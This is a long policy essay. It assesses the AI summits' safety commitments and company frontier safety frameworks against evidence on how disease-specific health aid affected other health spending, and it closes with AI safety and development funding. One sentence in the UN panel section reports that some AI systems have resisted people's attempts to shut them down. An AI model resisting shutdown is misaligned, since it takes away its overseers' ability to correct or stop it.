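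METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated list, names six companies with no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices.

METR found that nine of the 12 published frameworks had thresholds for dangerous capabilities, nine had conditions for halting deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development. Only six companies had both kinds of halting condition: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, an Emirati company. So fewer than a third of the signatories had put the strongest part of the Seoul pledge, the commitment to halt, into their own rules.

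Four of those six have since backed away from it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own, in some cases because a competitor might not pause. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic turned several binding commitments into industry-wide recommendations that it did not promise to follow alone. The institute, which campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, did not grade Microsoft or G42. It graded Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) and found that neither had published a framework.

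The frameworks are also vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored all 12 against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Low scores are not surprising, since those industries have had decades to develop their methods. But a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most could do much better now. No company scored above 25% on defining how much risk it would accept.

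The Seoul text let companies change their approach if they explained the change in public. Stelling and colleagues found that some had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. Participants at a summit focused on safety might have asked them for one. Velasco and colleagues credit the yearly schedule of the early summits with keeping participants accountable, but this works only if someone at the next summit checks whether they kept their commitments.

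The idea of published frameworks has had more success in law. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI have to give regulators a framework. Under California's SB 53, a developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation.

### Dilution and the rival explanations

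Many people close to the early summits think the broad agenda weakened their work on safety. Transformer's *India's AI summit is trying to do too much* (2026), written just before the Delhi summit, argues that first Paris and then Delhi diluted the core that made the series useful. Nicolas Miailhe of AI Safety Connect, an international dialogue group, told Transformer that a good consultant would advise the organisers to push one theme or perhaps two, not seven.

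A broad agenda could weaken the safety task because a host can ask only so much of visiting leaders and executives. In 2024 the hosts asked AI companies to set limits on dangerous models. In 2026 the Indian organisers asked them to share data on how people use AI and to make their models work better in more languages. Both requests are reasonable, but each used up some of the host's influence.

Abhishek Singh, one of the lead organisers in Delhi, rejected the criticism. He called the agenda "wide and comprehensive" and said the safety of frontier models was still under discussion. He also argued that the conversation had moved on since Bletchley because "the worst has not come true". Two years without a catastrophe is weak evidence about the next two, since the models are much more capable now.

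If the added subjects had displaced safety, they should have gained some of what safety lost, but at Delhi they did not. On access to computing power, skills and energy efficiency, as on security, governments noted voluntary initiatives with no dates attached. Their promises seem to have been weakened on every subject. The breadth of the agenda could have been the cause, if organisers with seven themes had no time to negotiate any of them properly, but there are at least two other possible explanations.

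The change of government in Washington may also explain why the summit texts are weak on safety. The second Trump administration took office three weeks before the Paris summit, where Vice President JD Vance complained about "hand-wringing about safety" and the United States refused to sign the declaration. It did sign the one in Delhi. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) suggests that Washington may accept voluntary cooperation while rejecting binding rules and new international bodies. A text weak enough for the United States to sign would be weak on everything, which fits the Delhi declaration well.

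But American policy does not explain the breadth of the agenda. The leaders in Seoul were already calling the next meeting the "AI Action Summit" in May 2024, months before the American election. In January 2025, Velasco and colleagues described its separate tracks on subjects such as work and culture. The American refusal to sign also left the other governments free to write a stronger statement in Paris, but they did not. Britain refused to sign as well, partly because it thought the text did too little on national security.

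The other possible explanation is money. Sinha (2026), in *India's AI Summit Could Prove to be New Delhi's Lost Opportunity*, argues that France and India both ran their summits as trade events to attract private investment. India drew pledges of more than $250 billion for infrastructure and $20 billion for advanced technology companies, according to Outlook Business' *AI Impact Summit 2026 Concludes* (2026). A government that is trying to attract AI companies has little reason to embarrass them. France had a particular reason to be tactful because Mistral, its leading AI company, was among the signatories that had missed the deadline.

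Velasco and colleagues point out that the early summits benefited from their hosts' expertise in advanced AI safety, which later hosts might not have to the same degree.

### The equity agenda at Delhi

Critics who care most about equity were just as unhappy with the Delhi summit. India presented it as a chance to make AI more democratic, but Sinha cites an analysis by the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, which found that the programme did not give more space to rights, privacy, non-discrimination or sharing the value that AI creates.

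Alanoca and Okolo (2026), in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, describe who was missing from the AI summit in India. Organisers left civil society groups out of the main discussions on the day the technology executives attended. The dates overlapped with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan, which kept some people away. A panel at which speakers raised these complaints was held in a distant room, in the last session of the last day. The summit was still far more open than its predecessors, with some 600,000 recorded participants, compared with about a hundred at Bletchley.

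Digital Watch's *The New Delhi AI Summit between inclusion and fragmentation* (2026) summarises a similar criticism by Marília Maciel, who thinks India broadened the debate but moved many of its priorities into working groups and voluntary schemes.

These complaints make Delhi a weak test of bundling, because poorer countries got no computing power, money or vote, only a charter that its signatories noted. The summit does show that a host can use the language of equity to hold a trade fair. That is a risk for a bundled regime, but a different one from development work crowding out safety.

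The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the AI industry, thinks the original vision of a safety summit has been diluted, but also that the commitments from Bletchley and Seoul covered too narrow a range of future risks. It adds that voluntary promises can create an illusion of progress while companies carry on as before. The record of the Seoul commitments gives some support to this last criticism, which applies to narrow summits as much as to broad ones.

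### Frontier risk in the UN panel and the safety report

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is the best evidence against the claim that a broad agenda weakens safety work. Its mandate covers the opportunities, risks and effects of AI, and its *Preliminary Report* (2026) went to governments days before a conference where most of them cared more about AI capacity than catastrophic risk. The panel still warned bluntly that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities, according to the United Nations. Rudaw (2026), a Kurdish news outlet, reports that the panel also found no scientific guarantee that AI will remain under human control and concluded that some systems have resisted people's attempts to shut them down.

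The Paris summit produced almost no text on safety, but the governments there had reaffirmed their commitment to creating this panel, which later wrote a good deal about the subject.

The International AI Safety Report also continued as the summits' agendas widened. Governments commissioned it at Bletchley, and an interim version was ready for Seoul. The latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, came out in February 2026, shortly before the Delhi summit, where Bengio presented it. More than 100 experts contributed, and 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU nominated advisers. The independent experts had full discretion over the content, so a host who wanted a more optimistic summit could not edit it.

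The two cases are not independent, because Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel. The panel could draw on people and evidence that a narrow project had spent more than two years assembling. It therefore shows that a broad body can communicate existing work on frontier risk, but not that it could have started that work without the earlier project.

If a broad agenda weakens the safety task, it probably does so more in negotiations than in scientific assessment. An expert panel with a wide mandate can add a chapter without shortening the one on loss of control. Ministers, however, have to agree on one text, and each of them can trade a sentence on safety for a sentence on something else. The Geneva co-chairs' list of agreements, which left out loss of control, would fit that pattern.

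### Britain narrows its institute

Unlike the summit hosts, Britain narrowed its agenda. On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended, the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Staff would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to make chemical and biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

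The change gave the institute a simpler mandate and closer ties to Britain's defence and cyber security agencies. It also offered some political protection, since Vance had mocked worries about safety that same week and a body with "security" in its name was easier for Washington to work with. The US government made a similar change to its own institute later that year, renaming it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

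The decision mainly hurt people whom biased systems treat unfairly. The institute's researchers can test some models before release. Britain's data protection and equality regulators can act against discrimination, but they usually see a system only once it is in use. The decision may also have made some foreign governments trust Britain less. A government that shares Orembo's view that the safety agenda overlooks the harms Africans face could take the new remit as confirmation, and British officials need such governments to cooperate on testing.

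The institute also did not narrow its work to catastrophic risks. The government gave it a new team, run jointly with the Home Office, to study criminal uses of AI, including fraud and child abuse images. These crimes are grave, but they are no more similar to an engineered pandemic than a biased hiring tool is. In effect, ministers replaced one set of everyday harms with another that fitted the word "security".

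It is hard to tell whether the change produced more work on catastrophic risk. Ian Hogarth, then the institute's chair, said its focus had been on security from the start, which suggests that staff had little bias work to give up. If so, the old remit had taken little effort away from the safety task, and dropping bias freed up little for it. A proper test would compare how many frontier models the institute examined for dangerous abilities, per member of staff, before and after February 2025, allowing for growth in the number of models and for better access to them.

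### Separating breadth from its rivals

The four summits can't settle the cause, because breadth and American policy changed at almost the same time.

| | US government open to safety commitments | US government hostile to them |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier safety as the main subject | Bletchley: no dated commitments, but a lasting scientific report | No summit |
| Several subjects | Seoul: one firm dated commitment | Paris and Delhi: none |

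No summit on frontier safety alone has been held since January 2025, so it is hard to tell whether the broad agenda or American policy caused the later failures. If such a summit had produced promises with deadlines, the broad agenda would look like the cause, but if it had failed as well, American policy would look like the more likely cause.

Some narrow efforts from that period come close, but the evidence from them is mixed. The Finland-Norway Call dealt only with frontier models, but it set no deadlines and neither leading power signed it. The network of AI safety institutes kept its technical focus but still dropped "safety" from its name. Both cases suggest that politics can weaken a narrow project too. But the United States and China set a month for the next exchange in their dialogue, which is more than either promised at Paris or Delhi.

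The two governments in that case may have succeeded because there were only two of them, rather than because their agenda was short. The same problem affects the comparison between Seoul and Paris, since Seoul's most specific texts came from a smaller group than the Paris statement did, and China's government did not sign them. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI regulation, notes that China went on to sign in Paris. A fair comparison would keep the same members and change only the number of subjects.

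The next summit, which Switzerland will host in Geneva in 2027, could test whether a broad agenda weakens the safety task. The American administration will be the same one that signed in Delhi. If the Swiss invite the same governments but negotiate frontier safety in a separate session with its own text, the summit will differ from Delhi's mainly in format and host. If that session produced dated commitments and the rest of the summit produced none, that would be good evidence that mixing the subjects had done harm. To rule out the investment explanation, researchers could compare what each host publicly asked of companies with the deals it announced with them.

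## What disease-specific money did to the rest of health care

Four AI summits are too few to show whether a broad agenda harms a narrow task. Health researchers have far more evidence, because donors quickly raised spending on a few diseases after 2000, and household surveys in the same countries recorded births, deaths and vaccinations before and after. PEPFAR, the American AIDS programme, concentrated at first on 15 "focus" countries. *The President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief and adult mortality* (Hein, Bagenda and Luo, 2020) reports that between 1998 and 2008, average HIV aid per country rose from $7.3 million to $240.5 million in nine African focus countries, and from $2 million to $24.6 million in 18 other African countries.

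### Deaths from the target disease

The best-known test of PEPFAR is a 2012 study by Eran Bendavid and colleagues. They used surveys that ask women about the survival of their siblings to build yearly records for more than 1.5 million adults in 27 countries. They then compared the change in adult death rates after 2003 in nine PEPFAR focus countries with the change in the other 18. This cancels out lasting differences between countries and anything that affected all of them equally in the same year.

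In 2003 the adult death rate was almost the same in both groups, at 8.3 per 1,000 in the focus countries and 8.5 in the others. By 2008 the rates had fallen to 4.1 and 6.9. After adjusting for age, income, HIV prevalence and other factors, Bendavid and his co-authors found that PEPFAR was associated with 16% lower odds of an adult dying in a given year, with a margin of error from 1% to 28%. KFF's *Estimated 740,000 Deaths In Africa Averted Between 2004-2008 In Association With PEPFAR* reports their estimate that about 741,000 fewer adults died between 2004 and 2008 as a result.

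Hein and colleagues reanalysed the data and also got 16%. But their list of surveys shows that only three focus countries (Kenya, Nigeria and Tanzania) and three of the others (Lesotho, Madagascar and Sierra Leone) had a survey late enough to record deaths in 2008. The fall from 8.3 to 4.1 is therefore partly a comparison between different sets of countries. The 16% estimate is more reliable because it compares each country with itself. Still, the United States did not choose its focus countries at random, and governments that could run a large AIDS programme may have been improving their health care anyway.

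An earlier study by Duber, Coates and colleagues (2010), *Is there an association between PEPFAR funding and improvement in national health*, found no such benefit. It compared WHO's national figures for 2000 and 2006 across 46 African countries. Only one of its 14 health indicators differed significantly between focus countries and the rest, and that indicator wasn't adult mortality. When Hein and colleagues limited Bendavid's data to the same years, the estimated fall in the odds of death was 13%, just short of statistical significance. PEPFAR's first full year was 2004, so the drugs had had little time to work by 2006.

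The Global Fund's record supports Bendavid's result. *Mortality changes after grants from the Global Fund*, which covers 1995 to 2010, found that adult deaths fell most where HIV was most common, as expected if treatment was the cause. Together, these studies leave little doubt that AIDS money saved a great many people from AIDS, though the exact number is much less certain than a figure like 740,914 suggests.

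### What happened to other health money

Displacement could have happened in two ways. Donors might have paid for HIV programmes by giving less to other health work. Or governments that received health aid might have used it to replace their own health spending and moved that money elsewhere.

In a 2008 study, Jeremy Shiffman followed donor aid from 1992 to 2005 for HIV/AIDS, population programmes, the control of other infectious diseases, and the general development of health services. HIV's share grew rapidly while aid for population programmes stagnated. But total aid for health and population quadrupled over the same years, so a programme whose share halved would still have had twice as much money. Shiffman concluded that HIV/AIDS funding had probably displaced some other aid, and that growth in the total had softened the effect. However, we can't tell from trends what donors would have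 given to family planning if AIDS had not existed.

*‘Show me the money’*, an analysis of American health aid from 1995 to 2019, found a similar pattern. HIV money seems to have been additional, since total aid rose with it, but the shares for health systems and reproductive health fell. *Has HIV/AIDS displaced other health funding priorities?* (Lordan, Tang and Carmignani, 2011) looked for displacement country by country and found it for malaria and general health services, but not for tuberculosis.

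Disease-specific aid was sometimes badly out of proportion to need. In 2003 and 2004, HIV aid to Ethiopia exceeded the government's whole annual health budget, although only 1.4% of people there had HIV. Rwanda received $47 million for HIV but $18 million for malaria, which was then its leading cause of illness and death. A Rwandan government report called this "a gross misallocation of resources".

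The best-known study of recipient governments, *Public financing of health in developing countries* (Lu, Schneider and colleagues, 2010), covers 111 countries from 1995 to 2006. The researchers calculated what each government spent on health from its own revenue by subtracting the aid that went through the government from its total health spending. They then estimated how that amount changed when aid changed.

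For every extra dollar of health aid to a government, its own health spending fell by 43 to 46 cents. After a correction for how budgets adjust over several years, the estimated fall was $1.01 to $1.14. At 43 cents, a donor would have to give about $1.75 to raise total health spending by $1, while at $1.14 no amount of aid would raise it. By contrast, governments spent more of their own money on health where aid to non-governmental organisations was higher, though Lu and colleagues could not explain why.

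Governments' own health spending nearly doubled over the period, so displacement here mostly means that it grew more slowly than it would have without the aid.

The data were poor, as Lu and colleagues acknowledged. More than a third of the WHO figures were missing, and WHO's and the International Monetary Fund's numbers often disagreed. Of $19 billion in health aid in 2006, they could trace only $5.7 billion to particular countries. The subtraction can also introduce errors. If a donor gave $10 million to a charity but the records put it through the health ministry, the researchers would subtract $10 million that the ministry never had, and the government would appear to have cut its own spending by the same amount.

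The economist David Roodman raised a different objection in Center for Global Development's *The Aid Fungibility Debate and Medical Journal Peer Review* (2012). Donors may give more health aid to countries whose governments spend little on health, which would produce the same correlation with the cause reversed. Lu and colleagues had used a statistical method meant to remove this problem, but it failed a validity test when Roodman simplified their version of it. He accepted that the correlation may well be real. He also pointed out that if health aid were completely fungible, PEPFAR would not have put anyone on treatment, which nobody believes.

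In *Retraction*, Batniji and Bendavid (2012) withdrew another criticism of Lu and colleagues' result, an essay that had attributed it to a few unusual countries. They had described one statistical model but reported results from another, and the model they had meant to use gave much the same answer as Lu and colleagues.

Dieleman, Graves and Hanlon, who supported the finding, retested it in *The fungibility of health aid* with 23 more countries and four more years of data, and still found substantial displacement. Federspiel and Borghi (2026), in *Aid, debt, International Monetary Fund conditionalities and domestic health financing*, found a far smaller effect. Across 105 countries from 2005 to 2019, 1% more health aid through a government went with 0.026% less of its own health spending, or about 16 cents less per dollar of aid at the average levels in their data. They found no displacement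 when the aid bypassed the government. The displacement through governments disappeared when they measured spending per person instead of as a share of the economy, so even the 16-cent estimate is uncertain.

Batniji and Bendavid's *Considerations in Assessing the Evidence and Implications of Aid Displacement* (2013) cites a study suggesting that the governments of Rwanda, Honduras and Thailand all spent more of their own money on HIV as donors gave more. Batniji and Bendavid suspect that aid is easiest to displace when it pays for something the government was already funding.

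They also question whether displacement is bad. A health ministry would probably object if the finance ministry moved its money to schools, but children might be better off. American states similarly divert between 10 and 75 cents of each dollar they receive in federal grants. The important thing is then what governments buy with the money they free up, and hardly any of them publish figures good enough to show this.

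### Whether other services got worse

The most alarming evidence came from *The Impact of the AIDS Pandemic on Health Services in Africa* (Case and Paxson, 2009), which used 41 household surveys from 14 African countries to follow care for children born between 1988 and 2005 and their mothers. In Malawi, the share of pregnant women whose blood was tested at a check-up fell from 54% in 1995 to 20% in 2005. In Zambia, the share of births with a trained attendant fell from 51% in 1988 to 37% in 2002. The decline was steepest in the regions with the most HIV.

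Case and Paxson measured AIDS itself rather than AIDS funding, although critics of AIDS programmes have sometimes cited their findings as evidence of what the funding did. The regions began to diverge in the mid-1990s, several years before PEPFAR existed, as nurses fell ill or left and clinics filled with AIDS patients. aidsmap's *Africa* notes that Case and Paxson did not yet have data on the later surge in aid.

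Their method also had a weakness. They had only one measurement of HIV in each region, from the most recent survey, and for their main estimates they assumed that HIV had risen in a straight line from zero in 1980. In 2020, researchers tried and failed to reproduce a central result from the version that Case and Paxson published in 2011.

Later researchers looked at HIV money itself or at the arrival of HIV services. Grépin, in *HIV donor funding has both boosted and curbed the delivery* (2012), and Lee and Izama (2015) compared whole countries. Nicholas Wilson, in *Can Disease-Specific Funding Harm Health?* (2015), studied places in Zambia that gained a new HIV service. Others studied individual clinics. *PEPFAR programs linked to more deliveries in health facilities by African women* (2012) covered facilities in eight countries, and a Brandeis University study, described in Medical Xpress'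 *Study finds HIV/AIDS funding does not undermine health care services* (2012), followed clinics in Rwanda for six years.

| Study | What it compared | Effect on other care | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grépin | African countries with more and less HIV aid, 2003–10 | Fewer child vaccinations where health workers were scarce; more blood tests in pregnancy | Donors send HIV aid to countries that differ in other ways |
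| Lee and Izama | Countries with large and small amounts of PEPFAR money, before and after it began | Newborn deaths fell more slowly in the countries with more money | Other changes in the same countries could explain the gap |
| Wilson | Places in Zambia before and after a service to stop mothers passing on HIV | Child deaths may have risen in the short term | One country, and no long-term result |
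| The PEPFAR deliveries study | 257 facilities with larger and smaller HIV programmes | More women without HIV gave birth in facilities with larger programmes | Columbia University's researchers studied facilities that Columbia supported |
| The Brandeis study | Rwandan clinics over six years | No harm to other services, and possibly some benefit | Rwanda's government was unusually effective |

A WHO-led review in 2009 found that global health initiatives had both good and bad effects on health systems, but that the evidence was thin. Findings from later studies still conflict, and there are some plausible reasons why.

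The simplest explanation is that services differ in what they share with HIV care. A clinic that tests pregnant women for HIV needs a laboratory and already draws their blood, so other blood tests become easier. Vaccinating a healthy toddler requires no laboratory or blood draw, but it does take a nurse's time, which HIV care also uses. This explanation fits both of Grépin's results well, including the finding that vaccination suffered in the countries with the fewest health workers.

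Studies inside funded clinics can also miss harm elsewhere. If an AIDS programme hires a midwife from a village health post, births at the programme's clinic go up and births at the health post go down. A study of the whole country could then record a loss even though a study of funded clinics would record a gain, so the Columbia and Lee-Izama results could both be right.

The effects also depend on how long clinics have had to adjust. A new service disrupts a clinic at first, as staff go away for training and learn new routines, and Wilson found harm only in the short term. Rwanda's clinics had six years, but the government was also introducing health insurance and bonuses for clinics that performed well, so the results can't be attributed to HIV money alone. *Integrating HIV clinical services into primary health care in Rwanda* (2009), an earlier comparison of clinics before and after HIV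 care arrived, also found no overall decline, but those reforms may have affected its results too.

It would not be safe to conclude from any of this that targeted money usually damages other services, or that it usually helps them.

### Money with a "system" label

If disease-specific money has uneven side effects, donors might do better to pay for general services directly. By the mid-2000s many said they were doing so. Marchal, Cavalli and Kegels (2009) examined what global health organisations meant when they claimed to strengthen health systems, and concluded that most of the strategies were selective and served the organisations' own disease programmes. They studied policies rather than spending, but people who later reviewed the grants reached a similar view.

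Aid can support a health system without strengthening it. A grant that pays an HIV nurse's salary for three years supports the system. A grant that helps a ministry plan, hire and pay its own nurses strengthens it, because the ministry keeps that ability after the grant ends. In 2018 the expert panel that reviews applications to the Global Fund found that most of the system money countries had requested was for support. The Center for Global Development also saw little evidence that the Global Fund's money had affected whole systems.

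Gavi's auditors found that officials in Sierra Leone had misused some of the cash Gavi gave for general health services, and Gavi asked for money back.

The health systems label did not bring a larger share of the money either. WHO and donors agreed in 2007 that health systems should have a higher priority, but *Tracking funding disparities in global health aid with machine learning* found that aid still followed the old priorities, with HIV receiving the largest share until the Covid-19 pandemic.

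One encouraging result for general funding comes from sector-wide approaches, in which donors fund a government's own health plan instead of running separate projects. Sweeney and colleagues found that this approach seemed to reduce displacement, although they had expected an increase because governments can move such money more easily. The reduction may only reflect donors choosing this approach in countries whose governments were already committed to health.

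General health services can be far less cost-effective in practice than on paper. The Center for Global Development's *New AI Philanthropy Should Fund Country Health Partnerships, Not Just Interventions* compares two imaginary clinics in a poor country. One offers the four most cost-effective treatments across all conditions, and the other offers the four most cost-effective for HIV. Each $1,000 saves 117 years of healthy life in the general clinic and 52 in the HIV clinic, or about $9 and $19 per healthy year. But the same post puts the cost at around $200 per healthy year for what poor countries' governments actually spend.

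These figures come from different methods, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the choice of treatments accounts for only part of the problem, and that an ordinary health budget could do much worse than a well-run AIDS clinic. The post's author proposes funding both the budgets and the national bodies that decide how to spend them, and discloses having managed a programme that supports such bodies.

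### The American cuts of 2025

In January 2025 the Trump administration froze almost all American foreign aid. A waiver soon allowed HIV treatment to continue but excluded most prevention. In March the secretary of state announced that the government was cancelling 83% of the programmes run by USAID, the American aid agency, which closed on 1 July. Murray, Dieleman and colleagues (2013), in *More Data and Appropriate Statistical Methods Needed*, had warned that nobody knew whether governments would restore their own spending when aid fell, even if they cut it when aid rose.

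Earlier evidence on whether governments replace lost aid was weak. In *Measuring the displacement and replacement of government health expenditure*, Dieleman and Hanlon (2014) treated rises and falls in aid separately. They estimated that displacement cost health budgets about $153 billion between 1995 and 2010, but their estimate of how much lost aid governments replaced was too imprecise to rule out much.

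In 2025 some governments replaced part of the lost funding. Nigeria's parliament added about $200 million to the health budget within weeks, and South Africa's treasury released 753 million rand, roughly a tenth of what PEPFAR had been spending there each year. Both responded quickly, but they are two of Africa's largest economies, and poorer countries had less to draw on. At least some of the replacement money must have come from other public services.

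Some targeted programmes suffered more than others. HIV treatment mostly continued, partly because of the waiver and partly because some governments already bought the drugs. South Africa pays for most of its own HIV response, so its patients could still collect their pills at public clinics, but it lost thousands of health workers whose salaries PEPFAR had paid, along with specialised clinics for groups such as sex workers and gay men. Prevention fared worse. UNAIDS, the UN's AIDS agency, reported that the number of people taking preventive HIV drugs fell by 38% in Uganda and 64% in Burundi between late 2024 and September 2025. It had also projected four million extra AIDS deaths by 2029 if all American support ended, but some support continued.

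The cuts in American aid also disrupted general health services. When WHO surveyed 108 of its country offices in March and April 2025, 58% reported disruption to health services and 66% to outbreak surveillance. The aid had paid for laboratories, data clerks and drug deliveries that many programmes shared. Sharing them had made the money more useful, but it also meant that cutting the HIV budget could leave a maternity ward without supplies.

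The Center for Global Development argues that services funded for a single purpose risk collapse when the donor leaves, and cites the USAID shutdown. The events of 2025 only partly support this. A programme's survival seems to have depended less on whether it was disease-specific than on whether the country's own government employed the staff and bought the supplies. A disease-specific programme on the national payroll could survive, while a general health project run by an American contractor could close within a week.

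Deaths from the cuts will be difficult to count. USAID also paid for the Demographic and Health Surveys, which Bendavid and his co-authors and Case and Paxson had used, and the programme stopped in February 2025. The Gates Foundation later paid to finish some of the surveys that had been under way. A country with no survey after 2025 can't easily compare its child deaths before and after the cuts, so the estimates will depend heavily on models for some years.

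Funding from other donors was shrinking too. The Global Fund cut $1.4 billion from grants it had already approved, and in November 2025 it raised $11.3 billion for its next three years, down from $15.7 billion in 2022. Even so, according to the Center for Global Development, the fund doesn't expect to leave South Africa, an upper-middle-income country, until well into the 2030s.

The United States changed its model more sharply. Its September 2025 strategy replaces most grants to charities and contractors with agreements between governments. Kenya signed the first agreement that December. The United States offered up to $1.6 billion over five years, and Kenya promised to raise its own health spending by $850 million. Lu and colleagues had recommended spending targets of this kind in 2010 to keep aid from displacing governments' own health spending. These targets matter more now, because aid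 given to governments is the kind that displaces their spending.

The new agreements still concentrate on HIV, tuberculosis, malaria, polio and outbreaks, and leave out much of the family planning, nutrition and maternal care that USAID used to fund. The money goes through the government, as supporters of general health systems wanted, but mostly for the diseases that donors had always preferred. The reform proposals of 2026 call for integrated care with less money. Sharing staff and buildings might save some money, but no study here suggests that the savings could make up for a fall in aid of about a fifth.

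A donor that pays generously for one clear goal, with a tool that works, can expect to get much of what it pays for. It should also expect the recipient to move some of its own money elsewhere, perhaps 15 cents for every dollar given and perhaps far more, unless the two agree in advance on how much the recipient will keep spending. Neighbouring activities tend to gain when they can use the same equipment and lose when they need the same scarce staff, so the number of trained staff matters more than the breadth of the programme's mandate. Calling the money "system strengthening" changes little unless someone checks what remains after the grant ends. Whatever the design, the work is likely to outlast the donor only where the recipient already pays the wages and running costs.

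## Whether AI safety and AI development compete for money and attention

HIV aid probably took money and staff from some other health services, and people who want more AI in poorer countries might fear that spending on AI safety would do the same to AI development. That could only happen if safety and development compete for the same limited money, staff or political attention.

### What governments and foundations spend on safety

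Britain publishes the clearest figures. Its science ministry, DSIT (2025), budgeted £66 million for the AI Security Institute in 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years, to continue the institute's current work. That is about 0.4% of the ministry's research budget, and the national weather service will get six times as much.

In October 2026 the government promised the institute another £120 million ($161 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*), but HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) does not give the number of years. If the new money covered the same four years, the institute would have about £90 million a year. The package also included £165 million for defences against biological threats and £130 million for cyber defence. Counting these as safety spending would make the total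 more than three times the £120 million promised to the institute.

Other institutes are much smaller. In October 2024 the Washington think tank CSIS put most of their budgets at around $10 million a year. That estimate is old, but Canada's plan to spend C$50 million over five years is roughly in line with it. In June 2026 a US House committee approved a bill to put the Center for AI Standards and Innovation into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

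Philanthropic spending is harder to add up because foundations announce grants separately and define safety differently. Two calls for technical safety research in early 2025 give a minimum. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving, planned to spend about $40 million, and Schmidt Sciences offered $10 million. AI companies also do safety research but don't publish comparable budgets.

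All these sums are tiny compared with private investment in AI in the United States, which Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts at $285.9 billion in 2025 alone.

### The proposed Global Fund for AI

A UN advisory body recommended a global fund for AI in September 2024, and Guterres's UN report *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) proposed a design for it. The report sorted countries into five tiers. Those in the lowest tier have little computing power, few specialists and unreliable electricity, and most have no national AI strategy. In 2024, 84% of the least developed countries had none, compared with 59% of all UN members.

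The fund would start with $1 billion to $3 billion and give these countries basic skills, computing power, data and models, along with a national strategy. Over two to four years, a group of them should reach the next tier, where governments test AI in schools, clinics and farming. If 40 countries shared $3 billion equally over four years, each would get about $19 million a year, nearly twice the CSIS estimate for a typical safety institute.

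Governments and foundations would provide most of the money voluntarily. Guterres also suggested some less usual sources:

- technology companies could donate 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of their transactions;
- the fund could sell bonds backed by donors' long-term pledges, as Gavi does to pay for vaccines early;
- creditors could cancel a country's debt if it invested the same amount in AI capacity.

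At the highest suggested rate, companies would have to apply it to $2 trillion of transactions to raise $1 billion. Guterres pointed to the charge on airline tickets that has raised more than $2.5 billion for the health agency Unitaid since 2006. France and other governments made airlines collect that charge, but a technology company could stop donating at any time.

Donors, UN agencies and representatives of the recipients would sit on the AI fund's steering committee, and independent experts would assess proposals. Guterres used the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria as a model for paying countries as they reach agreed targets. He also suggested closing the AI fund once it had met its goals.

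Frontier safety is not among the fund's stated purposes. The closest is training legislators, regulators and officials to write AI laws and take part in talks on international standards. A ministry could probably get money to train an AI regulator, but it would have a harder time getting money for a laboratory that tests whether models can help people make pathogens, unless it could present the laboratory as part of a national AI centre. Governments that want the fund to pay for safety work would do better to write that into its rules at the start.

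In New Delhi, Guterres said his $3 billion target was less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue, according to UN India, though that is true only of the very largest companies. No pledges seem to be public as of early December. The UN progress page *Objective 5.9* lists a milestone on AI financing as completed, but that milestone only required submitting the proposal. Guterres's term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to raise the money.

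### The African Development Bank and UNDP initiative

In February 2026 the African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme (UNDP) launched the AI 10 Billion Initiative in Nairobi. They hoped to mobilise up to $10 billion and create 40 million jobs by 2035, according to eTrade for all's *African Development Bank, UNDP and partners launch the AI 10 Billion Initiative* (2026). By October the goal had become $1 billion a year for a decade and a contribution to 25 million jobs (UNDP, 2026). Dividing $10 billion by 25 million jobs gives $400 per job, so nearly all the jobs would have to come from other spending or the wider use of AI.

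The initiative mainly directs money, much of it not new. The partners think governments, development banks and private investors already have the capital and need a shared focus. In each country, they will look for ways AI could raise productivity, prepare projects for financing and bring investors together. They will start with five countries and aim to reach twenty by the end of 2027. Their examples include spoken advice for farmers in their own languages, credit tools for market traders and help with clinical decisions.

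None of these examples is safety work, though iAfrica reports that the initiative is meant to build trust, along with data, computing capacity, skills and capital. Building trust could include checking whether a medical chatbot gives sound advice. It is unlikely to include testing for catastrophic misuse, because the initiative finances projects through loans and shares in businesses, and such tests earn nothing for investors.

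The two schemes would suit different countries. Guterres found that countries in the lowest tiers have great difficulty getting private investment or loans, so the AI 10 Billion Initiative could easily fail to reach the countries that the Global Fund for AI is meant for.

In another African proposal, made in November, Akinwumi Adesina, a former president of the African Development Bank, called for a $10 billion fund to anchor a wider $50 billion effort (Whitehead, 2026, *Adesina Proposes $10bn Fund to Put Africa at the Front*). Guterres had already warned in 2025 that AI funds might duplicate each other's work and compete, and that several had been announced without a clear source of money. For now, a new development fund probably faces more competition from other development funds than from safety institutes.

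| Money for | Amount | Date | What the figure includes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £66m, then £60m a year | 2025/26 to 2029/30 | Planned budget for its current work | DSIT |
| UK AI Security Institute, extra | £120m ($161m) | October 2026 | New money over an unstated period | HM Treasury |
| Most other safety institutes | About $10m a year each | October 2024 | An outside estimate | veda.ng |
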